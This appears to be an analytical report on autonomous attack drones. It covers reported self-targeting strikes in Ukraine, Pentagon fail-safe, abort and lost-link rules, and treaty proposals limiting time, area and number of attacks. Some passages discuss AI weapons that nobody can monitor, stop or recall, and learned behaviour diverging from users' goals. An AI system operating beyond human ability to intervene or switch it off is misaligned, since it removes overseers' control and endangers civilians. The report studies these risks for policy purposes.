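In 2026 two reports described drones that went further and selected their own targets. One was about a Ukrainian test around mid-2024 near Chasiv Yar, a town west of Bakhmut. The test became public on 10 June 2026. The source was Alexander Kokhanovskyy, founder of the Ukrainian drone company Aero Center, who spoke at a press event organised by Ukraine's embassy.

By his account, ten quadcopters flew three to five kilometres in about ten minutes and then switched to what he called Terminator mode. They searched a defined part of the front and attacked whatever their software recognised as a target. The operators could not see video or intervene. "There is no connection to the drone at all," he said, as quoted by Tom's Hardware. Human pilots later flew other drones over the area and concluded that the quadcopters had hit "a couple of soldiers, one truck".

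The evidence for the deaths is thin. Glavcom's *Автономні дрони без пілота вперше знищили окупантів в Україні*, which summarises the original New Scientist report, reports that no video of the attack exists. The pilots inferred the result from what they saw later, in a sector where many other weapons were killing people. Their count would also explain only a few of the ten drones, and the others may have hit nothing or something the pilots missed. Small Wars Journal's *Fully Autonomous Drones Reportedly Kill in Ukraine* (2026) notes that Kyiv has not confirmed the test. Kokhanovskyy makes drones for a living, which is a reason for caution, but his account is specific and would be awkward for a Ukrainian company to invent.

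He said that nobody had used the method on a large scale, because the defence ministry bans full autonomy in the final stage of an attack. He added that officials and companies were discussing whether to relax the ban. Major Danylo Polozhukhno, an officer in a drone regiment that took no part in the test, told New Scientist that his unit always keeps an operator in control.

### The strike on Zaporizhzhia

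The second report concerned an attack on 6 July 2026, when about six Russian Molniya drones, small fixed-wing aircraft, flew towards a petrol station in the Ukrainian city of Zaporizhzhia, 14 kilometres from the front line. One hit the wall of an apartment building and exploded near people sheltering there. It killed three civilians: Oleksiy Svirin, Roman Karpiy and Tetiana Bubynets, a 19-year-old accounting student.

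The New York Times published an investigation on 24 August, and Meduza's *NYT* (2026) sets out what Ukrainian officers, drone specialists and forensic investigators told its reporters:

- The drones had video cameras but no antennas for contact with an operator.
- None of the group was transmitting radio signals.
- Investigators found Jetson Orin modules inside, small computers made by the American company Nvidia.
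- The module's contents were not encrypted. They included pictures of the terrain for navigation, and code listing the kinds of object the drone had been trained to attack.

The investigators concluded from this that an operator had programmed the drone to fly to the petrol station, where its software would pick the exact target, probably propane tanks.

Nearly all of this evidence comes from one side in the war, and Outlook India notes that Russia has not publicly confirmed it. Some of it has outside support. The reporters photographed modules in two drones that had failed to explode, and Nvidia confirmed they were Jetson Orins, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia Jetson Orin-guided Russian AI drone killed three civilians in Ukraine*. The newspaper did not show the wreckage of the drone that killed the three people.

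The drones sent no radio signals and had no antenna. This supports the claim that nobody was flying them well, since a pilot needs some way to reach the aircraft. A drone that simply flies to fixed coordinates would also be silent and have no antenna, but the code distinguishes these drones because it lists the kinds of object they could attack. The code does not record what the software had selected on 6 July, so it remains an inference that the software selected the propane tanks.

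The immediate cause of the deaths was that the drone failed to clear a building. Published accounts do not suggest that its software mistook the victims for a target, and even perfect target recognition would not have saved them. A pilot watching the video might have flown the drone over the building or turned it away. The mission was also dangerous by design, because even a successful attack would have set off fuel tanks in a city.

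The drone had no radio link from launch to impact. An ordinary drone with a lost-link routine responds to a loss of signal as a failure, but this one had no signal to begin with, so no timer could start and no order to stop could reach it. At 25 metres a second, a 14-kilometre flight takes more than nine minutes, compared with 20 seconds for a drone that locks on at 500 metres.

Kateryna Bondar, the CSIS researcher behind the 2025 study, told the newspaper that this was the first documented case of civilian deaths from a Russian drone with fully autonomous targeting. Earlier cases may have gone undocumented. Four months before, in *How Russia Is Building a Sovereign Drone Ecosystem for AI-Driven Autonomy*, Bondar (2026) had judged that Russia had "likely" already fielded such a weapon, the V2U, and was continuing to use it despite civilian casualties. Ukrainian analysts had found no parts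 in the V2U that would let an operator control it. They also reported that V2Us used visual markings to coordinate with one another, which avoids the need for radio between drones.

Zaporizhzhia has since put up plastic sheeting at odd angles around propane tanks to confuse image recognition. It has also put up roughly 240 miles of netting. If the sheeting makes a drone miss the tanks, the drone will still come down somewhere else. Ukraine has been testing its own self-targeting system against fuel stores and military equipment in occupied Crimea, according to its former defence minister, Mykhailo Fedorov. Nobody has reported deaths from those tests.

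### What carrying on costs

Jamming tends to be heaviest where the fighting is heaviest. Smoke, damaged vehicles and fleeing civilians are also more common there, so operators are most likely to lose contact with a drone where its software's decisions most need checking.

An invented example shows the size of the trade-off. An army sends one drone at each of 100 vehicles that operators have picked. Of the vehicles, 95 are military and five are civilian ones that the operators have mistaken for military. Jamming cuts the link to 60% of the drones before the final approach. Where the link holds, the operator recognises four out of five mistakes in time and calls off those attacks. Any attack that goes ahead has an 80% chance of hitting.

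| Design | Drones sent | Military vehicles hit | Civilian vehicles hit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breaks off when jammed | 100 | 30 | 0.3 |
| Carries on when jammed | 100 | 76 | 2.7 |
| Breaks off when jammed | 250 | 76 | 0.8 |
| Has a link that nobody can jam | 100 | 76 | 0.8 |

Carrying on gives the army two and a half times as many hits and more than eight times as many mistakes. The fairer comparison is with an army that breaks off when jammed but sends enough drones to do the same military damage. Its drones hit 0.8 civilian vehicles, against 2.7. These figures are for drones whose targets a person has picked. If the software picks them, the five initial mistakes could become many more, especially where military vehicles are rare. (US policy restricts what a weapon may attack after losing contact.)

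Soldiers have a strong objection to the third row. Someone has to build and launch the 150 extra drones, and CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* (2026) reports that a mission with a single small attack drone already takes three to six people. The paper describes drones that have lost their link as "scrap" that falls out of the sky or drifts off course. Ukraine has fewer soldiers than Russia and wants to keep them away from the front. A drone without a control link also does not reveal its operator's location to an enemy trying to kill the operator.

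Breaking off an attack can also endanger bystanders. The army in the third row loses contact with 150 drones. Small attack drones are rarely built to return with a live charge, and any that drop where they lose contact leave explosives on the ground, much as the M85 did. Operators can also control drones poorly. Breaking Defense mentions pilots who are exhausted, badly trained or shaking with fear, and software that holds a correctly chosen target may do less accidental damage than they would.

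Militaries also fear falling behind. Valerii Zaluzhnyi, Ukraine's former commander-in-chief, predicted in 2025 that by 2027 people would be partly or fully removed from decisions about which targets to attack. CSIS argues that indefinite caution is "not a neutral posture", because Russia learns from each use of such weapons, and wants the United States to start experimenting with them in its own training exercises. The risk of falling behind is a good reason to test autonomous drones on a range, where nobody has to rely on them yet, but a weaker reason to use them near civilians.

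Critics reply that a person's decision before launch cannot replace one during the attack. Castellanos-Jankiewicz (2026), in *AI Is Killing Autonomously. Time for New Rules*, argues that once a drone is jammed, only what people did before launch can count as control. The operators at Zaporizhzhia had selected a category of object and never saw the people they killed. Castellanos-Jankiewicz, who calls for a treaty, describes human control in such conditions as an illusion. That is too strong for last-stage guidance, where an operator has seen the particular target moments earlier, but much closer to the truth for a drone that selects a target after nine minutes out of contact.

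In an essay republished by Homeland Security Newswire as *When Weapons Can Learn, Humans Need to Stay in Control*, Ayeza Areej calls for continuous monitoring of such weapons and reliable ways to intervene in or deactivate them. Operators cannot monitor or control a drone without an antenna after launch, although an onboard clock could still end its mission.

Fibre-optic drones, listed in the last row of the table, avoid some of these problems. Russia and then Ukraine adopted these drones, which trail a cable that radio jammers cannot affect, so the operator keeps the video feed and the controls until impact. The cable limits the drone's range and may snag or break. Russia also uses mesh networks, in which nearby drones relay one another's signals. Armies have little reason to give up human control where a cable can reach. Anthony King, a researcher at the University of Exeter, argues that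 human control is for now the more effective way to fight as well as the more ethical one.

Investigators also need to be able to find out what a drone did. Small Wars Journal warns that weapons without a data link may leave no operator logs or video, which makes unlawful attacks easier to deny. In Zaporizhzhia, investigators learned what the drones could attack because the modules were unencrypted. Encryption would have hidden that evidence, but it is the sensible fail-secure measure for an army that expects to lose drones over enemy territory.

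## The Pentagon's design rules for unmanned weapons

The Department of Defense's *Unmanned System Safety Engineering Precepts Guide for DoD Acquisition* (2021) sets out 36 principles, called precepts, for managing, operating and designing unmanned systems. It includes guidance on what an unmanned weapon should do when its communications link drops, its steering breaks or its software goes wrong. A separate document, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), usually known as Directive 3000.09, sets the department's policy on weapons with autonomous functions, whether or not they have a crew aboard.

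The directive binds the department, while the guide is advice. The guide's precepts state what designers "should" do and are meant to influence designs without dictating them. The guide also recommends, but does not require, that a programme departing from a precept record its reasons and that an official with the authority to accept the extra risk approve them.

### Safe "except to the enemy"

The guide defines a safe state as one in which a system's risk is acceptable for what it is doing and where it is. A drone with armed weapons is not in a safe state in storage or in transit to the front, but the same drone is in a safe state, "except to the enemy", when it is engaging a target. Engineers need a definition like this because a weapon that always had to be harmless would be useless. But the definition also makes the first fail-safe condition easy to meet, since a safe state exists wherever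 somebody judges the risk acceptable.

The guide's glossary defines a safe state more strictly, as one in which the system can do no harm to people or anything else. The difference could matter if, for example, a drone's camera fails 30 seconds before the drone reaches a tank. A designer could argue under the first definition that carrying on is an acceptable risk, but the glossary's definition would require the drone to disarm or turn away.

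Neither definition mentions civilians near the target. The guide counts unintentional deaths as mishaps, so a risk assessment should include the danger to bystanders, but the guide gives no figure for how much danger is acceptable.

One operating precept is more cautious, telling crews to consider an unmanned system unsafe until they have verified that it is in a safe state, including after it has been out of sight or out of contact. A crew recovering a drone that returns with its bomb still attached should therefore assume the bomb is live.

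### Stopping on command and stopping alone

Under design precept 8 (DSP-8), an unmanned system should have an abort function that puts it into a safe state. The guide's examples of when to use it include a weapon that is about to attack a friendly target, and a drone that has not followed an order sent to its whole group and has to be stopped individually. The system should also be able to abort by itself when it detects an internal fault or tampering.

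Under a related operating precept, the operator should be able to abort the mission "if appropriate and feasible". The override should be separate from the AI software, so that the software cannot block it, and may need its own command channel so that one fault does not disable both. Depending on the weapon, aborting might mean disabling it, making its explosive safe or destroying it.

The precept's hedge is realistic, because no abort signal can reach a drone while an enemy is jamming its only link. But designers help decide what is feasible. If they leave out the radio to save money or avoid detection, an operator cannot send an abort signal, and the precept no longer requires that ability. The Russian drones at Zaporizhzhia, which had no antenna for contact with an operator, could in principle have met this precept.

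An abort switch must also be hard to trigger by accident. The guide gives the example of a switch that needs two separate actions in a fixed order, and adds that the controls must be simple enough for the operator to finish both in time. If the second action takes two seconds, a drone flying at 25 metres a second travels another 50 metres during the delay.

Under DSP-11, a system that suffers a serious failure and receives no order should move to a safe state that its designers or operators chose beforehand, and its performance should degrade gracefully. The guide gives the example of an unmanned boat whose steering cable snapped. The boat detected the failure and entered its preset safe state, which left it spinning until it ran out of fuel. The guide suggests a remote shut-off switch as an alternative.

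The boat arguably met all three fail-safe conditions, since it had a fallback, detected the failure and carried out the fallback without help. A boat circling on empty sea may do no harm, and it is easier to avoid than one heading for the shore at full speed. In a harbour, it could hit swimmers or other vessels, and a recovery crew would have to wait or approach it while it was moving. A remote switch would solve that problem only while the radio worked. The boat could instead cut its own engine, but then it would drift, perhaps towards the enemy. The guide therefore recommends choosing the fallback based on factors such as the vehicle's location, surroundings and remaining performance.

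In another of the guide's examples, a drone loses its link just after arming its weapons and receiving an order to fire. When contact returns, the drone and its weapons should go back to the state the operators expect. The guide also suggests limiting how long an undelivered message stays valid. Without a limit, a drone might reconnect after several minutes and obey an order to fire on a road that now has a bus on it.

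### Safety features, chosen targets and learned behaviour

DSP-10 aims to prevent a single fault or shared cause from producing a serious accident. The guide's detailed advice on this precept recommends at least two independent safety features, each able to prevent the weapon from arming, launching or firing. Another precept recommends separate "arm" and "fire" messages, which the weapon accepts only in the right order. Each message should result from a separate action, and at least one should originate outside the vehicle that launches the weapon.

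This is close to the nuclear engineers' approach and has the same gap. The features do not help once an operator has deliberately released both and the recogniser picks the wrong vehicle.

DSP-14 says that autonomy should select and engage only targets that "have been predefined by an authorized human". How much protection this gives depends on what the person has to define. An operator who marks a particular lorry on a screen has checked it, but one who loads pictures of a type of lorry has not checked any of the vehicles the drone will meet.

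Directive 3000.09 defines a *semi-autonomous weapon* as one intended to engage only individual targets or specific target groups that an operator has selected. A particular formation of enemy tanks counts as a specific target group, but "tanks" or a particular model of tank does not. A drone that searches for any tank of a given model is therefore an autonomous weapon under the directive, however carefully someone defined the model.

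The detailed advice under DSP-14 also recommends that an operator's approval of a target expire after a time that suits the mission. This is especially useful because it needs only a clock. With an expiry time of one minute, a drone that locks on to a vehicle 500 metres away could finish its attack, which takes about 20 seconds at 25 metres a second. If the drone flew for nine minutes after its last contact, the approval would expire before it could attack. In that time, a lorry moving at 10 metres a second can travel more than five kilometres, and a different vehicle may be standing where it was.

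The guide also restricts weapons that keep learning. Under DSP-13, newly learned behaviour should not affect a system's safety functions until engineers have validated it. A drone may record what it sees and develop new decision rules during a mission, but it should store those rules for later testing. Otherwise, if only some drones of a model kept learning, they would start to behave differently from the rest.

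The ban covers only behaviour that affects safety. Elsewhere the guide allows systems to learn during a mission if the likely benefit justifies the risk of using unvalidated rules. In a weapon that selects targets, though, almost any change to the recogniser would probably affect safety.

### Checkpoints for software that nobody can fully test

According to the guide, no finite series of tests is certain to reveal every outcome of a learned function, and there may be no written specification to test it against. A chart rates simple automatic functions as verifiable, the less advanced kind of autonomy as partly verifiable, and the most advanced kind as "TBD" (to be determined). The guide also calls it "completely unknown" whether designers can achieve full autonomy while preventing a machine's goals from diverging from those of its users.

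The guide's main remedy is the *deterministic checkpoint*, a point at which a person or a program reviews what the autonomous software plans to do. The checkpoint gives the software a task, compares the resulting plan with fixed limits, and authorises the plan if it is within them. If an operator has to approve the action, the checkpoint sends them the plan and the result of the check. The guide cites the ASTM standard for runtime assurance as one way to build such a checkpoint.

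The guide lists limits for software checkpoints on how long a function runs, where it operates and how it moves the vehicle. The list does not include whether the target is the right one, for the same reasons that apply to runtime assurance generally.

The guide's term also covers human review, although people are not deterministic. An engineer can show that a program rejects every plan that crosses a boundary, but not that a tired operator will reject every mistaken target. The Patriot crews were human checkpoints, but they relied on the classification they were supposed to check.

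### What Directive 3000.09 requires

One of the directive's purposes is to minimise "the probability and consequences of failures" that could lead to unintended engagements. An *unintended engagement* is an attack on people or objects that commanders or operators did not mean to attack. The term also covers unacceptable harm to civilians around an intended target. Failures include those caused by human error, jamming, decoys and unforeseen situations, as well as by faulty parts and code. Under the directive, a recogniser that works as built but mistakes a bus for a tank has therefore failed.

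Probability and consequences give designers two ways to reduce harm:

expected wrong attacks = probability of failure × wrong attacks per failure

If a weapon fails once in 1,000 missions and attacks six wrong objects each time it fails, it attacks six wrong objects per 1,000 missions on average. Limiting the weapon to two shots reduces that average to two. Making the weapon fail a third as often would achieve the same reduction, but that is usually much harder to prove.

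The directive says that minimising failure means reducing unintended engagements to "acceptable levels" while still achieving the mission, not avoiding all risk by never attacking. The Pentagon's research chief oversees the development of minimum thresholds for risk and reliability, but the directive itself gives no numbers. By comparison, the 1968 nuclear criteria allow a one-in-a-million chance of nuclear detonation per accident, and Amended Protocol II allows 10% of certain mines to fail to self-destruct.

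The Pentagon's directive requires each weapon to complete its attacks within a period and a geographic area "consistent with commander and operator intentions". If it cannot, it must end the engagement or get further input from an operator before continuing. If it has also lost its link to the operator, it can only end the engagement. The directive sets no maximum period or area, so a commander could choose ten minutes and one field, or a day and a province.

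American policy does not require a human to approve every attack, though many people believe it does, as CSIS's *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread* pointed out before the 2023 revision. The Pentagon's directive requires designs that allow "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". Most new autonomous weapons also need approval from three senior officials before formal development and again before use. Among other things, the officials check the limits on time and area, the risk to anything that is not a target, and the plans for testing.

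Several kinds of weapon do not need this review. The largest exemption is for supervised systems that defend bases, ships and vehicles against sudden or massed attacks, provided they target equipment and not people. Patriot's automatic mode fits this description when used against missiles. The directive does not cover mines. The deputy defence secretary can waive the senior review in cases of urgent military need, but the waiver clause does not cover the basic design requirement on time and area.

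### The rule on lost communications

The best-known American rule about lost links comes from the 2012 version of the directive. It applied only to semi-autonomous weapons carried on or built into unmanned platforms. If communications failed or deteriorated, such a weapon was not to select and engage any target or specific target group that an authorised operator had not already selected.

Under this rule, a drone that lost its link could still hit the tank its operator had marked, as many drones in Ukraine do, but it could not look for a different one. The rule did not apply to weapons on crewed aircraft or ships, or to autonomous weapons that had passed the senior review, even though autonomous weapons are the most likely to choose a new target when nobody is in contact with them.

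The 2023 directive no longer contains the rule. It exempts a semi-autonomous weapon from senior review only if the weapon has no mode in which it is intended to work autonomously. A drone designed to pick its own targets when jammed has such a mode, so it needs approval. The change may matter less than it seems, because the 2012 rule was also a condition for avoiding senior review, and neither version bans the design outright.

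The 2021 guide keeps similar wording as advice under DSP-14. This advice covers unmanned weapons generally, but only in the event of "unexpected communications issues". The guide separately recommends that systems distinguish a planned loss of contact from an unexpected one. A drone built without a radio never loses contact unexpectedly, so the advice does not literally apply to it, although the general precept about predefined targets still does.

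### The revision ordered in June 2026

The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) ordered the defence secretary to update Directive 3000.09 within 90 days and review it every year. The Office of the Federal Register's *National Security Presidential Memorandum on Artificial Intelligence in the National Security Enterprise* (2026) dates the order to 5 June, which made the deadline 3 September. In early December, the 2023 version was still the latest available to the public. The Pentagon may have issued a revision without publishing it, so any changes are unknown.

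The memorandum gives only general instructions for the update. It says that earlier administrations' bureaucracy slowed the adoption of AI, and calls for removing unnecessary barriers. It also requires AI systems to be "reliable, robust, steerable, and controllable", and defines controllability as the ability to monitor a system's operation and outcomes and take corrective action as needed. This definition would rule out a drone that nobody can contact after launch if it were applied strictly to each weapon. A fleet as a whole might meet it if somebody only studied the results and corrected the software before the next mission.

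In July 2026, Tan argued in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* that the definitions needed updating but not replacing, and identified disagreement about what "autonomous weapons" means as a critical gap. A Senate panel has also approved rules on AI and autonomous weapons, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026).

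Other Pentagon documents suggest a move towards more autonomy and faster approval. In April 2026 the military revised its doctrine for choosing targets without announcing it. The new text, which Bloomberg reviewed, says that the speed of future war "may require the joint force to adopt completely autonomous systems", according to NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*. It also says that relying on AI alone raises serious moral and legal dilemmas, and it calls for clear ethical guidelines but does not supply them. A Pentagon official told Bloomberg that a human is always in the loop for critical decisions and that the department's AI does not select or strike targets by itself. The official was describing current practice, which the 2023 directive does not require.

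In September, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth signed a memo to speed up the approval of weapons against drones. The armed services may no longer repeat a safety review of the same system for the same use unless a material change creates a new risk, according to ExecutiveGov's *Hegseth's Memo Targets Barriers to Counter-UAS Employment*. Commanders must also weigh the danger of delay against the danger of using the weapon. These rules are reasonable for systems that shoot at uncrewed drones, and duplicate reviews of the same evidence add little safety. But with learned software, a change in the weather or the enemy's equipment can be material even if the weapon and its official use stay the same.

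Hegseth also announced a new Autonomous Warfare Command, due to begin initial operations by October 2027 (Vincent, 2026, *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*). Its mission is to field large numbers of affordable unmanned systems, so any shared fault that the reviews miss could affect many more weapons.

### Discipline and undetected errors

Supporters see the rules as a workable way to make a programme state in advance what its weapon may attack, where and for how long, and what it does when something breaks. An analyst told Breaking Defense that before 2023 it had not been clear how to start a senior review, and that the revised directive set up a process for carrying one out. Michael Horowitz, then director of the Pentagon's emerging capabilities policy office, described the revision more modestly as "relatively minor clarifications and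 refinements".

Human Rights Watch (2023), which campaigns for a treaty on autonomous weapons, welcomed some added design constraints and review requirements but objected that waivers remained and key terms were still ambiguous. The phrase "appropriate levels of human judgment" is ambiguous, for example, because a reviewer who thinks a human choice made before launch is enough can approve a weapon that another reviewer would reject.

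A more technical objection is that many of the requirements apply only after a person or the system has detected a failure. Under DSP-14, for instance, a weapon that detects a fault in its target classification should alert the operator and stop selecting targets. If the recogniser misclassifies a bus as an armoured vehicle with high confidence, the weapon detects no fault and can attack the bus without departing from this advice.

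The requirements differ a great deal in how far they depend on detection:

| Requirement | What makes it act | Protection for a misidentified bus |
|---|---|---|
| Abort function (DSP-8) | An operator's order or a detected fault | Only if somebody or something notices in time |
| Preset safe state (DSP-11) | A detected serious failure | None if the error goes undetected |
| Two safety features (DSP-10) | Always in place until released | None after a deliberate release |
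| No unvalidated learning (DSP-13) | Always in place | Prevents new untested errors, but not old ones |
| Predefined targets (DSP-14) | The operator's selection | Good if the operator chose the individual vehicle, poor if only a type |
| Time and area limits (directive) | A clock or a position reading | Good outside the limits, none inside |

The objection holds for the abort function and the preset safe state, but not for the rules as a whole. Limits on time, area and the operator's selection still work when the recogniser misidentifies a target with high confidence, although commanders can weaken these limits by setting them generously.

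The directive also covers errors that appear after a weapon enters service. Officials have to set up monitoring for changes in the environment or the data that could cause failures, and tests have to show that engineers can reprogram the system quickly enough to correct unintended behaviour. These are the right measures for recognition software that encounters snow or a new kind of decoy for the first time, but they rely on somebody collecting the results, which is difficult if the weapons are single-use and send nothing back.

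There is some evidence that monitoring is a weak point. The US Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, surveyed officials on ten military AI projects, including some that identify targets. Three did not know whether anyone would continuously monitor their projects after deployment, according to KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026). Four said their requirements did not align with the Pentagon's principles for responsible AI, which are set out in a 2021 memo and encourage such monitoring. The division that helps teach these principles had filled three of its ten authorised posts by February.

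The survey covered only ten of more than 300 projects, and some of the ten were at an early stage or were not weapons, so it cannot show how often programmes ignore the directive. Outsiders have little other evidence, because Pentagon officials repeatedly declined to tell DefenseScoop (2023) whether any autonomous weapon had been through the senior review and won approval. Outsiders therefore cannot tell whether the reviewers have ever rejected a design, or what they counted as an acceptable risk.

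JSP 936, *Dependable Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Defence* (2024), from Britain's Ministry of Defence, covers military AI generally, from office software to weapons. It contains much less guidance than the American guide on arming, aborting or losing a link, so it is less useful to an engineer deciding what to build. But it is clearer about who is accountable. Its first part is a directive that defence organisations must follow, and they have to appoint senior officers who answer for the responsible use of AI.

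### AI companies' models in weapons

In 2026 a dispute between the Pentagon and Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, raised the question of whether a supplier may limit how its models are used. The Pentagon wanted to use the models for any lawful purpose. Anthropic refused to allow their use in fully autonomous weapons or for mass surveillance of Americans, arguing that current models were not reliable enough for such weapons. The Pentagon designated the company a supply chain risk, and Anthropic challenged this in court. By October Anthropic had asked the full federal appeals court in Washington to rehear the case, according to The Vanguard USA's *Pentagon issues AI contract templates for unbiased LLM rules* (2026).

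OpenAI reached its own agreement with the Pentagon and argued that its models would be kept out of autonomous weapons because they would run only in the cloud, not on computers aboard drones or missiles. A weapon without a connection could not use them.

Keeping the model off the drone is a better safeguard than a promise about use, because an inspector can check where a model is running more easily than what every user intends. It works well for a small drone under heavy jamming, which can't rely on a distant server during its final approach. But under the directive, a weapon is autonomous if it can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator, whether or not it carries its own computer. A gun at a base with a cable connection could take its target selections from a server hundreds of kilometres away. A cloud model could also draw up a list of targets before launch,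 or help to write the software that a drone carries. Contracts and policy would have to prevent these other uses.

A company that supplies a model through the cloud may also be able to switch it off. The June memorandum requires agencies to ensure that no company or adversary can disable, degrade or prevent the use of an AI system that American forces depend on, or materially change it without the government's knowledge and approval. The memorandum names no companies, but it requires agencies, as far as the law allows, to end contracts with any that repeatedly act against its policies. Agencies can grant exceptions of up to a year.

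The Pentagon shares the nuclear programme's fear of "denial of authorized use". A supplier that can shut down a model during a battle could leave soldiers undefended, and an enemy that stole the supplier's access could do so deliberately. The supplier's engineers also can't see what is happening at the front, so they are poorly placed to decide when a weapon should stop.

That is a strong argument against a remote off switch controlled by the company, but a weaker one against limits that both sides agree on before deployment. A contract that excludes autonomous weapons does not surprise anyone in combat, because commanders know from the start that they need a different system for that job. The memorandum is worded so broadly that officials might apply it to both the off switch and the agreed limits.

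## The Geneva talks: limits on time, area and target

The Pentagon can change its rules on its own, and they do not bind Russia, Ukraine or any other country. A treaty could set common limits. Diplomats have discussed one in Geneva since 2014 under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, whose Amended Protocol II sets the reliability figures for mines. Several of their proposals restrict where a weapon operates, for how long and how often it attacks. These restrictions limit the damage from a mistake even if neither the weapon nor any person notices it.

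### What the Red Cross proposes

Since 2021, the ICRC has recommended that governments ban two kinds of autonomous weapon and restrict the rest. The first is unpredictable weapons, whose effects the user cannot adequately understand, predict or explain. The second is weapons that target people. A working tank remains a military target wherever it goes, but a soldier who surrenders or is too badly wounded to fight becomes protected from attack. A weapon that identifies people by a sensor profile of the human body does not detect that change.

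For all other autonomous weapons, the ICRC wants limits on the type of target and on the duration, area and scale of use. It would also allow them only where no civilians are present, and require human supervisors who can intervene and switch the weapon off.

The ICRC's delegate told the Group of Governmental Experts in September that the law requires people to control a weapon's effects in a particular attack, not necessarily the weapon itself. The delegate also pointed out that the draft set no maximum area or time, according to an automatic transcript of the debate, the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026). The ICRC regarded its measures as a minimum that every autonomous weapon should meet, with the details varying from case to case.

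It asked the group to restore an earlier restriction to "military objectives by nature", such as tanks and warships. Other objects are military targets only because of their location, purpose or use. A school, for example, is a military target while soldiers are firing from it, and normally stops being one when they leave. If a commander launches an autonomous weapon at such a building, the soldiers may have left by the time the weapon attacks.

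### How an outer limit caps the damage

Suppose a weapon's recogniser mistakes every civilian vehicle for a target, and nobody notices. If it attacks each vehicle no more than once, then

most wrong attacks possible = the smallest of *n*, *r* × *t* and *m*

Here *n* is the number of civilian vehicles in the area during the mission, *r* is the number of attacks the weapon can make per minute, *t* is the time allowed in minutes, and *m* is the number of attacks its commander has authorised. If there are five civilian vehicles per square kilometre and the weapon can attack once every three minutes, the limits work like this:

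| Area | Time | Attacks authorised | Vehicles in the area | Attacks possible in the time | Most wrong attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 km² | 2 hours | No limit | 50 | 40 | 40 |
| 4 km² | 2 hours | No limit | 20 | 40 | 20 |
| 4 km² | 30 minutes | No limit | 20 | 10 | 10 |
| 4 km² | 30 minutes | 4 | 20 | 10 | 4 |

The formula does not include the recogniser's error rate, so nobody has to measure it. This is a large advantage over a safeguard whose coverage depends on which errors the testers thought of.

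The area limit is weaker than the table suggests because new vehicles keep entering the area. If one more civilian vehicle enters the four square kilometres every minute, 140 will have been there after two hours, and the second row's maximum goes back up to 40. The clock and the counter still work regardless of traffic. Limiting each weapon also does little to restrain a large fleet, since 100 weapons with four attacks each can make 400 wrong attacks. Only a limit on the whole operation prevents that. The formula also counts only attacks, and one attack can kill several people, as when a single drone killed three in Zaporizhzhia.

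A limit on target type does not cap the harm in the same way, because the weapon relies on its recogniser to apply it. The limit is still useful because it rules out lorries and buildings whose status can change after launch.

The most dependable of these limits, the number of attacks, was nearly dropped from the talks. The chair removed the phrase from a set of suggested edits because the broader term "scale" already covered it. The ICRC, Norway and Nigeria were among those who asked for it to be restored. Norway's delegate described the limit as a practical way to make a weapon stop after a certain number of attacks until somebody authorises more.

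### What the drafts said about switching off

The GGE on LAWS draft of December 2025 contained the most detailed provisions on failure. It prohibited the use of these weapons if their effects "cannot be anticipated and limited" as the law requires. It also said that states should take several measures:

- limit the types of target, duration, area and number of engagements;
- prevent the system from significantly changing its mission parameters without human intervention, including through learning during use;
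- ensure that somebody can deactivate the weapon "in a timely manner and/or" equip it for self-destruction, self-deactivation or self-neutralisation;
- keep it inside a defined perimeter and use it only against military objects.

The draft's third measure uses terms from the mine protocol but, unlike the protocol, sets no deadline for a weapon to become inoperative and no limit on how many may fail to do so.

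The words "and/or" matter even more, because they would let a state choose either a deactivation command or a timer and leave out the other. A command needs an alert operator and a working link, while a timer needs neither. A drone with no radio would comply if it had a timer, and the timer would have to allow at least enough time to reach the target, which took over nine minutes at Zaporizhzhia. A drone with only a radio switch would also comply, although a jammer could disable the switch. Requiring both would close these gaps for a single-use drone but would not suit a ship's defensive gun.

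By 1 September 2026, the draft under discussion referred to the ability to deactivate or neutralise the weapon, according to Human Rights Watch's *Convention on Conventional Weapons Group of Governmental Experts on Lethal Autonomous Weapons* (2026). Delegates then argued over whether a user needed that kind of ability during an attack. Ireland proposed that people keep the capacity to give effect to their judgement throughout the weapon's operation. Singapore's delegate objected that this was impossible in air defence, where threats arrive within seconds, leaving no time to intervene.

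Norway's delegate replied that the wording did not require constant control. When the law requires a judgement, the user must be able to apply it to the weapon at that point. For a missile defence system, that could mean deciding beforehand when to switch it on. For a drone that searches for an hour, a decision before launch might not be enough, because the law requires attackers to reassess when circumstances change.

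Pakistan's delegate distinguished between planning an attack carefully and being able to stop it. This is the right distinction for a fail-safe, because care before launch can't give a drone a receiver it was built without. Singapore's objection is sound for the last seconds of a missile attack, but it is a poor reason to exempt slower weapons from the requirement.

States also disagreed about whether the measures were obligations. The ICRC and Egypt said all of them were required. Israel wanted the text to call them measures that states can take "where appropriate", and Canada did not regard them as cumulative obligations. Bangladesh warned that permissive wording would turn essential safeguards into options.

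### China's test of termination

China has proposed a way to identify weapons that nobody should have. In papers to the group in 2018 and 2022, it listed five characteristics, which the later paper used to define "unacceptable" autonomous weapons:

- The weapon is lethal.
- It operates without human intervention or control throughout its task.
- Nobody can terminate it once it has started.
- It kills indiscriminately, whatever the conditions or targets.
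- It learns by itself and extends its functions beyond what people expect.

The third criterion makes the lack of an off switch a reason to ban a weapon. An inspector could test much of this criterion by checking for a receiver, a timer and a shutdown mechanism.

The usual objection is that the ban would cover only weapons that met all five criteria, and hardly any would. Nobody could call off the drones at Zaporizhzhia, but their code listed particular kinds of object to attack, and investigators did not report that the drones kept learning in flight, so they would probably have been acceptable. A manufacturer could also avoid the ban by adding a timer, even one that ran for a week. Any weapon that killed indiscriminately would already be illegal, so the ban would add little to existing law.

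China's list needs more than one criterion, because a ban on everything that cannot be terminated would cover most ammunition. Nobody can recall an artillery shell, for example, but it flies for only a minute or so towards a place somebody has chosen. A more useful test would combine three features: the weapon selects its own targets, nobody can stop it, and it has no short time limit. That would cover a drone that searches a district for hours without a communications link, but not the shell. The test would also need a rule for whether a drone counts as impossible to stop when it has a receiver but the enemy is jamming it.

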